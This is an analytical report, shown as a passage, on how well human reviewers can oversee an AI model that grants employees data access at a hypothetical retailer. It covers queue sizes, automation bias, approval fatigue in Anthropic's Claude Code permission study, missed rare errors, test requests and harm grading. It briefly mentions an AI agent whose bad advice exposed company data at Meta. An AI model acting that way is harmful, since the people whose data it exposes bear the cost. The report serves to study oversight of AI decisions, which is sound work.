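This works only if any of the ten can review any request. Many of the errors a person can correct can be caught only by someone who knows the particular data or the requester's work, and few people do. Even finding a less restricted table that would meet the requester's needs can depend on what Meta (2025) calls "tribal knowledge".

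Suppose only one employee at Brackley understands the customer call recordings, and she can spend an hour a day reviewing requests for them, which is enough for six. If an average of 5.4 requests arrive each day, the mean turnaround is 1.7 working days. If an average of seven arrive, her backlog grows by one request a day. Hiring more people to review other data would not shorten her queue.

The company could also hire someone to help her, but he would have to learn why it made the recordings, what it told callers and which earlier requests caused trouble. Only she can teach him, and she already has a backlog, so the queue would probably get longer for the first few weeks. Writing down what she knows would help, and a model could use the same notes.

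Separate queues also produce very unequal waits. NIH has separate committees for data from its different institutes. In a public comment to NIH, one respondent wrote that several committees decided requests in one to three business days, while researchers had recently waited two months for the one at the National Cancer Institute. Under its charter, that committee was supposed to review requests within 21 business days. This is one person's account, but it describes what happens when a committee with spare time cannot take another's requests.

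### Requests from software agents

A person usually looks at one table, thinks about it and then asks for another. Mangtani and colleagues point out that agents explore many paths at once. An agent investigating a fall in sales might try 15 tables within a minute and need permission for six of them.

Even a small increase in requests causes long delays when a reviewer is already busy. If reviews take up 90% of her time, 10% more requests raise that to 99%, and the mean turnaround goes from 100 minutes to nearly 17 hours.

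There are no good public figures on how fast agents' access requests are growing. ZenML's *Agentic Transformation of Enterprise Data Analytics at Scale* (2026), a summary of a talk by a Meta engineering director, reports that agents' queries at the company rose 30-fold in six months. Most of those queries may have used data the agents could already read, and ZenML notes that an agent may make many queries to answer one question. Shopifreaks' *Meta’s infrastructure VP says firms have about 20 months to rebuild* (2026) relays a similar account from Barak Yagour, a vice president of engineering at Meta, who said that one engineer now starts many agents.

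Okta, which sells software for managing access, reports in its *Businesses at Work Report 2026* (2026) that access requests and certifications (confirmations of existing access) grew more than eight to eleven times over two years. Some of that growth could come from Okta gaining customers or from existing customers moving more of their reviews onto its software. If Brackley's requests grew eightfold, it would need about 4,444 reviewers.

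Surveys at least agree that the use of AI agents is growing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports that 74% of organizations already used agents or other automation that needed credentials, according to a 2026 survey of over 500 security professionals by the SANS Institute, a training organization. Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* reports that companies surveyed by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks expected their number of AI agents to grow by 85% in a year. If half of Brackley's requests came from agents and those requests grew by 85%, it would need 792 reviewers instead of 556.

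Brackley could reduce the number of requests the reviewer has to read by letting an agent ask once for all the access its task requires. But she would then have to judge broader access before anyone knew which tables the agent would use.

### What data access committees report

People already review every request for data in much of genetic research. Scientists who want to use genetic data usually apply to a data access committee, which checks who they are and whether their study fits the consent that donors gave. Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, surveyed 35 members of such committees between March and June 2022. Of these, 12 were in North America, 12 in Europe and 11 elsewhere.

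The sample is small, and the researchers recruited part of it from a working group they led. Lawson also works at the Broad Institute, which runs DUOS, and the survey asked about DUOS. The results are useful as reports from people who do this work, but they are weak evidence of how common each answer is among committees generally.

Twenty respondents said their committee received fewer than ten new requests a month, nine said between 11 and 100, and six said more than 100. Only two said their committee reviewed more than 100 a month, so some of the busiest committees may have been falling behind, though researchers might also have withdrawn some requests or never completed them. Half of the respondents said demand had grown over time, and 41% said it was steady.

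Even so, reviews were slow. Of the 33 people who gave a time, 14 said a review took a week or less, 10 said two to three weeks, seven said four to five weeks, and two said more than six. Lawson and colleagues infer that a researcher who needs data from four committees will probably wait at least a month. That is reasonable, because if committees vary as the survey suggests and work independently, the chance that at least one of the four takes four weeks or longer is about 72%.

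Reading time cannot explain most of these delays. A committee that spends 30 minutes on each of ten monthly requests needs five hours a month. Nineteen of the 35 respondents reported reviews of two weeks or more, but only 15 served on committees that received more than ten requests a month. At least four respondents therefore reported slow reviews on committees that received ten or fewer a month.

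Of the 35 respondents, 25 named incomplete applications as a common cause of delay, 12 named checking the researcher's identity, 10 named disagreements within the committee about what the data's terms allowed, and 8 named checking the researcher's institution. Twenty also said that their committee often or always went back to the original consent form, which takes time but gives reviewers evidence that the application does not contain.

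Committees also multiply the work by having several people read the same request. Thirteen respondents said the full committee took part in each review, 18 said some of its members did, and four said a single person did. Thirteen said decisions had to be unanimous. If nine people at Brackley each spent 10 minutes on every request, the company would need 5,000 reviewers.

Lawson and colleagues quote US officials who oversee NIH's genetic database as saying that "throwing more people at the crank" would not simply speed up the process. The quotation comes from a 2021 *Nature* article, and neither that article nor the survey paper includes figures from the officials to support it. Their claim fits the survey respondents' main complaint, because another reviewer cannot supply information that the applicant left out.

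More staff time would probably help some committees. Twenty-five respondents said that committee work was not part of their job description, and Lawson and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of assigned staff may cause some of the delays. Someone who reviews requests between other duties may take a week to get to one that needs only half an hour.

### Whether committee members would automate the work

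Of the survey's 35 respondents, eight were not at all interested in a system that approved or rejected requests without human review, and 16 were interested but unsure how it would work. Respondents were most willing to accept such a system where the terms of use needed the least interpretation. Ten would accept it for data that donors had released for general research, six for data limited to health research, five for data limited to particular diseases, and four for research on ancestry.

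The paper also reports that 60% supported automation for general, health and disease-specific data. That figure appears to be the sum of the ten, six and five answers. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so as few as ten people, or 29%, could have supported it.

Respondents were much keener on software that helps people decide. Thirty expected better records, 25 expected more consistent reviews and 22 expected faster ones. Fourteen worried the software would be too complicated or annoying to use, and ten doubted it would save much time.

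Follow-up interviews with 17 committee members between April and August 2022 showed the same preference (Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues, 2024, *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators*). All 17 rejected full automation. They thought judging sensitive uses of data required understanding the ethical, legal and cultural context. They were most enthusiastic about automating the first check of an application, which they often described as a bottleneck. Application forms ran from three to 18 pages, and software could flag a missing document before a committee member opened the file.

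The participants gave all these opinions in 2022, about rule-based software rather than today's language models. The bottleneck they described would still be a sensible place to start. If incomplete requests cause most of the delay, a program that returns them immediately could save more time than one that makes the final decision.

### How small an organization must be to review everything

Small organizations do not need 556 reviewers. With Brackley's review times, one full-time reviewer can handle at most 36 requests a day. At 90% load, with a mean turnaround of 100 minutes, the limit is about 32.

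A full-time reviewer who can handle 32 requests a day can serve 160 employees if each of them, together with any software agents working for them, makes one request a week. If each makes one request a day, the reviewer can serve only 32 employees. A data owner who has one spare hour a day for reviews can keep up with about five requests a day.

An organization with too many requests for one reviewer can hire a second without necessarily raising the cost per employee. At one request per person per week, reviews take the full time of one employee in 180, whether there are 180 employees or 18,000. But the reviewer in the smaller organization may know every table and most of her colleagues. The larger organization's 100 reviewers do not have that knowledge, so they must either specialize, which splits the queue, or review requests they do not understand.

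Even a small organization may find little by reviewing every decision. At Brackley's error rates and 32 requests a day, the model would make about one wrongful grant every three months, and the reviewer would have to spot it among roughly 1,900 proper grants. She would also come across about three wrongful denials a week. With so few requests, however, she could decide them all herself, and the organization would not need a model.

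## How well people review long queues, and what improves their accuracy

Brackley's 556 reviewers could read every decision and still miss most of the model's errors. The value of their work depends on how often they recognize the errors they see, and people have often done badly at this in studies.

### Approval by habit

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

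Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts that ask them to allow a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but people can dislike a plan for many reasons that don't apply to a single command.

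A better test is to show people a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

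Anthropic published the study to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, even if people caught three times as many of these commands on their own projects, they would miss more than half.

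A permission prompt takes seconds to answer and interrupts other work, while a full-time reviewer at Brackley has ten minutes per request and no other duties. Answering permission prompts is more like the work of a data owner who answers requests on her phone between meetings.

### Automation bias

People can approve by habit even without advice from a machine, and automation bias makes this worse when a model also recommends a decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong.

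A Brackley reviewer makes an error of omission if she skips the store manager's payroll request because the model did not mark it as unusual. She makes an error of commission if she approves the fraud investigator's request for home addresses even though she has the newer policy open in front of her.

Experts are susceptible to automation bias too. Green reports that police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces the bias but does not eliminate it, and explaining an algorithm's advice sometimes makes people trust the advice more even when it is wrong.

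But people don't always defer to algorithms. Judges across the United States regularly overrule algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, and Green concludes that overruling them usually makes the outcome worse. In the earlier formula for the error rate after review, automation bias lowers *c*, the share of the model's errors that the reviewer corrects, and misplaced distrust raises *h*, the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overturns.

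### Why refusing is harder than approving

A reviewer who refuses access also takes a personal risk. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a manager wrongly removes someone's access, people notice quickly and she alone is responsible. If she wrongly confirms it, nobody notices at once, and she shares the responsibility with everyone who approved it earlier. Refusing may also take more work, as it did for Brackley's payroll team, which had to write an explanation for each refusal.

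Managers often don't understand the permissions they are confirming. A permission may be called "FIN_RPT_07_W" and have no description. If a manager cannot tell whether her team needs it, she will probably keep it, because removing it might stop somebody's work.

Baumer and colleagues cite earlier research on a real organization where reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the permissions they checked. Ten specialists interviewed by Baumer's team estimated that, on average, 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organizations are excessive. If both figures applied to the same organization, its reviewers would have removed at most one in 19 excessive permissions. The true ratio could be quite different, because the 22.8% is based on expert guesses.

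### Missing what is rare

Wrongful grants are also easy to miss because they are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested whether rarity itself makes people miss things. Participants looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, a little like an X-ray of a suitcase. They missed about four times as large a share of the tools when 1% of the pictures contained one as when 50% did.

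Many later experiments found the same effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At Brackley, about 0.05% of grants are wrongful.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one. This shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, so the true average may be lower. Professional radiologists and baggage screeners were not reliably less prone to the shift than novices. There was no reliable sign that rarity makes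 people worse at telling targets from other objects.

These results apply only partly to access requests. Anyone who looks straight at a hammer in a picture can recognize it, but a reviewer may have to phone somebody to tell an improper request from a proper one. People tend to stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 400 requests may similarly ask fewer questions about the next one.

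But rarity can also have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without being told whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to put more of the doubtful items in it. A reviewer who rarely sees an improper request might likewise start refusing harmless ones.

The difference seems to depend largely on feedback. People miss more rare targets when they learn after each answer whether it was right, because they mostly learn that there was nothing to find. Access reviewers usually get feedback only when people they have refused complain. That probably pushes them towards approval, but the meta-analysis covers only visual searches, so it cannot confirm this. Brackley should expect its reviewers to miss rare errors, but should not use miss rates from these experiments in its own calculations.

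### An experiment on periodic access reviews

Baumer and colleagues studied access reviews directly, first interviewing ten specialists for about an hour each. All were in Germany and had at least five years' experience. They rated how well 13 ways of guiding a reviewer's choices addressed five known problems: the number of decisions, reviewers' lack of knowledge, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases.

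One of the 13 was to preselect an answer that the reviewer can change. The specialists gave this the highest score for addressing the number and frequency of decisions, because it saves work. They gave it the lowest score for addressing lack of knowledge and human error, because they feared people would accept the preset answer without thinking. The researchers chose it for their experiment partly because of this split.

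The study had 102 participants, recruited at a university, who were mostly students of business informatics and IT security. Each played the manager of a marketing department with teams for graphic design, social media and events. A one-page document explained what each team did. The participants reviewed 160 permissions, half of which were needed, and the document contained enough information to decide every one.

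The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups of 34. One group saw no preset answers, one saw every permission preset to "accept", and one saw every permission preset to "reject". The table gives the average for each group. The two rows that separate unneeded from needed permissions are calculated from the published averages for removals and accuracy.

| | No preset | Preset to accept | Preset to reject |
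|---|---|---|---|
| Time in minutes | 26 | 19 | 21 |
| Permissions removed | 67.5 | 66.1 | 77.2 |
| Unneeded permissions removed, of 80 | 60 | 59 | 64 |
| Needed permissions removed, of 80 | 8 | 7 | 13 |
| Balanced accuracy | 91.9% | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| Mental demand, from −3 to +3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Frustration, from −3 to +3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of needed permissions that staff still have and the share of unneeded permissions that they don't have. A participant who removed nothing would have scored 87.2%, because staff lacked most of the unneeded permissions from the start.

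Presetting "reject" led people to remove about ten more permissions, about half of which staff needed. Baumer and colleagues write that this group removed fewer unneeded permissions than the group without presets. They infer this from the share of unneeded permissions among those participants kept, but their averages for removals and accuracy imply that the "reject" group removed slightly more unneeded permissions.

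The groups differed significantly in permissions removed, mental demand and frustration, but not in accuracy. But with 34 people in each group, the study had only a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so presets may still affect accuracy. Presets also cut the time taken by up to a quarter, though the researchers do not list time among the significant differences.

Participants wrongly changed about 14% of correct presets and failed to correct 21% of wrong ones. When there was no preset, they made errors on 17.5% of permissions. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the model was wrong more than about 15% of the time. It would raise the error rate of a model like Brackley's from 2% to about 14%.

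That is probably too pessimistic, because the presets in this experiment were the same for every permission and participants had no reason to trust them. People advised by a good model would probably overturn fewer of its right answers but also correct fewer of its wrong ones.

Participants spent an average of eight seconds on each permission. Overall, those who spent longer were not more accurate, but the six people who finished within six minutes averaged 77.1%, lower than if they had left every preset answer unchanged. Two people kept every preset answer. Participants judged their own performance fairly accurately, so asking reviewers how well they think they did may be useful, although employees may answer less honestly than students.

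This task was easier and less awkward than a real review, because half the permissions were unneeded and no real colleague would lose access. Two of the four researchers worked for Nexis, the company whose software they used, although they published their data so others could check the results.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many laws depend on people being able to protect the public from bad algorithms. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

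Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms rely on an ability to judge the algorithms' decisions that people often lack. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. Giving the employee real discretion doesn't help if she overrides correct decisions and approves incorrect ones. Under policies that require meaningful involvement, she is supposed to understand the algorithm and consider all the relevant information, but explanations often fail to help people spot errors, and people give extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasizes.

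Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes. This makes review difficult, and judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

Green also thinks requiring oversight can do harm, because it reassures the public and shifts blame from the people who chose the system to those who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a wrong facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators. When bad advice from an agent exposed company data at Meta, the company's spokesperson similarly pointed to the checks its engineer had not made.

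Frequent agreement with the algorithm is a bad test of oversight in a system like Brackley's, although some of the guidance treats it as a sign of poor oversight. Brackley's model is right 98% of the time, so a perfect reviewer would agree with it 98% of the time, and pressure to disagree more often would make her overturn good decisions.

The strongest reply to Green is that a reviewer may have information the algorithm lacks. The manager of Brackley's resigning buyer only has to know that he is leaving, even if she is no better than the model at judging requests in general. Green cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he accepts that better-designed tasks can help. His evidence is therefore strongest against reviewers who have only the information the algorithm has.

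Even so, the reply supports human oversight only where the reviewer has that extra knowledge and uses it, and an organization can't assume she does. Green would require agencies to justify their oversight with evidence and get public approval before using an algorithm. A private company has no equivalent of public approval, but it can measure how well its reviewers perform before it relies on them.

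### Shorter queues

The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests that people should review fewer decisions at a time. Brackley could arrange this cheaply by giving reviewers other work after every ten requests. If it instead halved each reviewer's daily total from 36 to 18, it would need 1,112 reviewers.

For periodic reviews, Baumer and colleagues suggest spreading the work over several dates or checking only permissions that are new or have changed. Their specialists also favoured grouping related decisions. When an employee leaves, for instance, his manager can remove all his access at once instead of making 30 separate decisions. But the reviewer may miss a permission that needs a different answer from the rest of the group.

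Breaking up a task does not always help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to reduce this effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Showing half of a picture's objects at a time did not reduce the effect, and making people wait before answering did not eliminate it. A timer that disables the "approve" button for 30 seconds is therefore unlikely to help much by itself.

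### Evidence before the recommendation

Brackley's review screen could start with the original request, the requester's current access and every applicable policy. The model's recommendation could come last, so that the reviewer can form her own view first. Green says tools that provide information without a specific recommendation are promising but need more testing.

The specialists in the access review study expected clear descriptions to help a lot with both lack of knowledge and human error. They also warned that too much highlighting can distract reviewers from what matters. Brackley's screen might therefore show four facts prominently and leave the other 30 a click away, although the person who chooses those four can still leave out an important one.

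Reviewers make mistakes even with good information. The students had a document that settled every decision, but those without presets still kept about a quarter of the unneeded permissions. Most of the work in providing a better screen is connecting it to the personnel system, access log and policies, and keeping those connections working.

### A judgement recorded before the model's

Brackley could also hide the model's recommendation until the reviewer has entered a preliminary decision. Green cites research in which this improved decisions people made with an algorithm's help. Recording a preliminary decision gives the organization a record of how often the recommendation changed a reviewer's mind, and whether the change was for the better.

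If reviewers must decide before they see the model's recommendation, the model no longer saves them any time. Brackley could do this for its 586 daily denials, which 17 people can read, but could hardly do it for all its grants. Since most requests are proper, a hurried reviewer could also enter "approve" every time and wait to see what the model recommends.

Asking reviewers a different question might help more. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose the object that most resembled the target, whether or not they thought a target was there. This eliminated the tendency to miss rare targets. In a later version, people then also had to say whether the chosen object was a target, and they again tended to miss rare targets.

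Brackley could show a reviewer ten requests, ask which one she would most like to investigate, and require her to phone someone about it before deciding. A reviewer can make a few phone calls a day more easily than an airport can search a bag from every ten passengers. The idea still needs testing on real requests, because the experiments used only visual searches.

### Written reasons

Asking reviewers for a written reason can make them stop and think, but it can also annoy them. One specialist told Baumer and colleagues about a user who typed question marks into every required note. That user could now ask a language model to write a convincing note.

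It also matters which decisions need a reason. Green reports that Allegheny County required staff to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval when they overrode the algorithm. If agreeing requires neither, it is easier than disagreeing, which may strengthen automation bias. An organization that is worried about wrongful grants should also require reasons for approving access to sensitive data.

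If each note takes one minute to write, Brackley needs 611 reviewers instead of 556. Neither Green nor Baumer and colleagues measure how many errors such notes prevent. A specific question would probably work better than an empty text box. For example, Brackley could ask the reviewer to name the person who confirmed that the project exists, which she can't do honestly without asking someone.

### A second reader

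If two reviewers each miss 40% of wrongful grants and their misses are unrelated, only 16% get past both. But their misses are often related, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people looked at the same pictures twice. In one kind of picture, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance.

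A similar problem seems to arise when one of the readers is a machine. In Anthropic's data, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Becker and colleagues report mixed results from experiments with two human readers and warn that the cost may be too high. At Brackley, a second reader for every decision would double the staff to 1,112. The money would be better spent if the two readers knew different things. For example, two people from the pricing team would not know that the buyer had resigned, but his manager would.

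When two people review the same decision, the second should not see the first one's answer, or she may simply agree with it. Each should also be responsible for her own answer, so that neither relies on the other to do the checking.

### Known test cases

Airports in many countries test their baggage screeners during normal work. Software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test. Brackley could test reviewers the same way, by mixing invented requests that they should refuse into their queue.

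Becker and colleagues tested whether such cases also make people more alert. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 pictures, 10% of which contained a T. In another session, the researchers added 50 test pictures and told the students after each one whether they were right. Some students got the tests scattered among the other pictures, and others got them in one block. Both methods helped students find more of the real targets, and false alarms remained rare.

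In the scattered version, all 50 tests contained a T, which raised the share of pictures with a target from 10% to 25%. Later experiments suggested that the tests helped because they made targets seem more common, not because of the feedback. The benefit also depended on how closely the tests resembled the real targets. Tests about payroll data may therefore do little to help Brackley's reviewers notice a new use of call recordings.

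Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets also improved detection in an earlier study by Wolfe and colleagues, but increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen.

If Brackley added one test for every five real requests, as in the student experiment, it would need 667 reviewers. Giving each reviewer one test a day would take less than 3% of her time. One test a day may be too few to make her more alert, but it would show how many errors she misses.

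### Calculating a reviewer's miss rate

Brackley can't easily learn this from real requests. A reviewer who reads grants comes across a wrongful one about every 54 working days, and nobody knows about the ones she misses. With test cases, the company knows the right answer in advance. If she approves *k* of *n* improper test requests, her estimated miss rate is

*k* / *n*.

Suppose a reviewer gets one test request that should be denied on each of 20 working days, and approves eight of them. Her estimated miss rate is 40%, but 20 tests are too few for a precise estimate. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a margin of error for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 61%. If ten reviewers together approve 80 of 200 tests, the interval for the group narrows to 33% to 47%. Even a reviewer who catches all 20 tests could have a true miss rate of up to about 16%.

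Brackley can use the miss rate to estimate how many errors reviewers missed. If reviewers with a 40% miss rate find six wrongful grants in a set of decisions, the set probably contained about ten (6 ÷ 0.6), so they missed about four.

The company should also include test requests that ought to be granted, because a reviewer who refuses everything would have a miss rate of zero. Suppose the reviewer discussed above wrongly refuses 2% of these requests and corrects 60% of the model's errors, whether they are wrongful grants or wrongful denials. If she also overturns 2% of the model's right decisions, she would raise the error rate of a model that is wrong 2% of the time to about 2.8%, as in the earlier example.

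These figures depend on realistic tests. If the tests are too easy, or if reviewers learn to recognize the invented names, the measured miss rate will be too low. Past errors with the names and dates changed make better tests than invented errors. Brackley should calculate a separate rate for each kind of error, since a reviewer may be good at spotting policy conflicts but poor at noticing false justifications.

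Some tests need help from other people. If the only clue is that an employee has resigned, the employee's manager has to know about the test and confirm the resignation when the reviewer phones. Otherwise the test would confuse the most careful reviewers. The software must also ensure that approving a test grants no access.

Managers should be careful about judging individuals on these results. Airport screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard may have to take more training. If Brackley required the same of anyone who missed more than half of 20 tests in a month, a reviewer with a true miss rate of 40% would fail by chance about one month in eight.

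## Sorting requests by fixed rules, possible harm and legal duty

People seem to review more accurately when they have fewer decisions to make, so Brackley needs to choose which of its 20,000 daily requests reviewers should see. It can do much of this sorting without a confidence score, which is an estimate of how likely the model's decision is to be correct, because company policies already settle many requests and Brackley can tell from the data involved which mistakes would do the most harm.

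### A procedure for sorting requests

The software first checks whether a policy already settles the request. Brackley, for example, lets every employee read store opening hours and lets buyers see supplier prices. A data owner made those decisions, so neither a reviewer nor a language model needs to make them again. The software should still check the request against the company's prohibitions before it grants access. Otherwise, a broad permission could override a narrow ban.

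The software then refuses requests that nobody at the company may approve. The ban may come from a law, a contract or a promise to customers. For example, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) cites a US rule meant to prevent certain countries, and people connected with them, from getting Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk. A manager can't waive such a rule, so if the software sent her a request that the rule forbids, she could only refuse it or approve it by mistake. Requesters still need a way to object that the rule doesn't apply to their case.

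Next, the software escalates requests that a person has to decide. For instance, Brackley's privacy team must approve access to home addresses. A person also has to decide when two policies conflict, when no policy mentions the purpose, or when a fact that a rule depends on is missing. The software also escalates requests to change the access rules, since one mistake in a rule affects every later request. Each escalated request should go to someone who can settle it, such as the requester's manager or the policy's author, not to whichever reviewer is free.

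These prohibitions and escalations are hard rules that settle a request or send it to a person regardless of the model's decision. The system grades the remaining requests by how much harm wrongly granting them could do. For high grades, the system offers the requester a more limited form of access before sending the request to a person.

### Grading the possible harm

Brackley could grade requests like this:

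| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Store opening hours | Purchase histories, supplier prices | Pay, home addresses, call recordings |
| Amount | Up to 100 people | Up to 10,000 people | More than 10,000 people |
| Reversibility | Viewed on screen, access ends within a day | Copied to another Brackley system | Sent outside Brackley or used to train a model |
| Requester | Employee whose team uses the data | Employee from another team | Contractor, or an agent that no employee supervises |

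The overall grade should be the highest of the four, except that a request for low-sensitivity data stays low however much data it covers. An average would hide serious cases. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, an employee's request to see one colleague's pay gets 3 for sensitivity and 1 for everything else, which averages 1.5.

The model alone decides requests with a low or medium grade. For medium grades, access could expire after 30 days, and people could check a larger share of the decisions afterwards. A person decides requests with a high grade before anyone gets access.

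The amount of data requested can be a poor measure of possible harm. The employee who wants his former partner's order history needs only one customer's record, so his request would get a medium grade. Brackley could escalate every request for a named customer's records unless software finds an open complaint under that name.

The table also leaves out the harm that delay can cause. If Brackley has to recall contaminated baby food, its safety team immediately needs a list of everyone who bought it, but that request would get a high grade and might wait until morning. Many hospitals let staff override a refusal in an emergency and then review the override. Brackley could allow the same for a few named teams.

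A grade measures how much harm a wrongful grant could do, but not how likely the grant is to be wrong. The buyer who has resigned would get the supplier prices at the first step, because policy lets buyers see them. The store manager's request for the payroll file would go to a human reviewer, which helps only if the reviewer is not from the payroll team.

### Lesser forms of access

Many people request a whole table because they don't know what else is available. A more limited form of the data may meet their need, but each form has its own weakness.

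Masking hides some columns or replaces names with codes. A long purchase history can still identify a customer, especially to someone who knows her.

Aggregation gives totals or averages instead of individual records, but a total that covers only one person is still that person's record. Agreements used by ICPSR, a social science data archive, therefore bar researchers from publishing table cells that describe one person, according to *The Data Tags Suite (DATS) model for discovering data access*. Two averages that are harmless separately can also reveal somebody's pay when combined. If ten employees earn an average of $40,000, and the average falls to $39,000 after one leaves, the one who left earned $49,000.

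Sampling lets a programmer see what a table looks like without reading all of it. It doesn't help someone who needs a particular customer's record, and the few people in the sample lose as much privacy as they would in the full table.

Temporary access expires automatically, but this doesn't remove copies the employee has already made. Brackley can combine several of these forms, as Meta does when it limits its previews with a daily data budget.

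The requester should be free to turn the offer down and explain why. The request and the explanation then go to a person. If Brackley instead forces people to accept data that doesn't meet their need, some will look for a workaround.

### Five requests at Brackley

A store planner asks for last year's opening hours. Policy lets every employee read them and no prohibition applies, so the software grants access at once, without sending the request to the language model.

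A marketing analyst asks for the email addresses of customers who have opted out of marketing, so he can send them one last offer. Under EU data protection law, a company must stop using someone's data for direct marketing once that person objects. Nobody at Brackley can approve the request, so the software rejects it and shows him which rule applies.

Suppose the fraud investigator again asks for the home addresses of 200 customers. Two conflicting policies used to apply to her request, but Brackley has since confirmed that the privacy team must approve it. A hard rule now sends the request to that team. The model can summarize the case, but its assessment doesn't affect where the request goes.

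An analyst asks for the purchase histories of two million customers to learn which products people buy together. Her request gets a high grade because it covers so many customers. But she doesn't need to know who bought what, so the system offers her a list of shopping baskets without customer numbers, payment details or exact times. She accepts, the new request gets a medium grade, and the model approves it.

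A software agent asks to send two years of purchase histories to an outside company, which will predict each customer's next purchase. Brackley could replace the names with codes, but the company needs each history in full, and Brackley can't take the copies back. No reduced version of the data would lower the request's grade, so a person has to read the contract and decide.

The time this procedure saves depends on how many requests stop at each step. Suppose policy settles 12,000 of the 20,000 daily requests, while hard rules refuse 100 and escalate 400. If 600 of the remaining 7,500 get a high grade and half of those requesters accept a lesser form, people have to decide 700 requests a day. At ten minutes each, Brackley needs 20 reviewers instead of 556. These shares are invented, so Brackley would have to measure its own. The model would still decide 7,200 requests a day alone, and the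 procedure does not show which of those decisions are wrong.

### How DUOS matches purposes with permissions

Software can easily match a role with a table, but requesters usually describe their purpose in free text, which is harder to match. Genetic researchers have dealt with this by turning purposes into codes. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which sets standards for sharing genetic data, maintains a vocabulary of these codes called the Data Use Ontology. DUOS, the Broad Institute's matching system, uses them.

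Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*, count five permissions and 13 modifiers in the DUO vocabulary. The permissions include general research, health research and research on a particular disease. The modifiers add conditions, such as ethics approval.

The process starts with the consent form, which sets out what donors agreed to. Someone translates its terms into codes and attaches them to the data set. A researcher who wants the data then chooses codes to describe her study. For a melanoma study, she chooses the code for disease-specific research and adds the code for melanoma from a separate list of diseases.

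An algorithm then compares the two sets of codes. It allows a purpose if it matches one of the data's permissions or is a narrower case of one, and if the study meets every condition. Melanoma is a kind of cancer, research on a disease is a kind of health research, and health research is a kind of general research. The melanoma study therefore matches data that donors released for cancer, health or general research, but not data limited to diabetes.

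The algorithm only suggests a decision. Terra's *Ontology and automation* explains that DUOS also lets the committee check whether the coding and matching were done properly.

Translating the data's limits and the research purpose into codes can introduce errors that the matching cannot detect. Lawson (2020), in *Next Generation Data Access Models*, separates three questions for the pilot tests: whether the data's limits can be coded, whether a research purpose can be coded, and whether the algorithm then decides as a committee would. The answer to the third question is of little use if someone chose the wrong codes.

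The phrase "commercial use" is one example. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) reports that some committees read a ban on commercial use as excluding companies, while others allow companies access for non-commercial research. Whoever codes the consent form has to choose one reading, and the algorithm then applies it consistently to every request, whether or not it is right.

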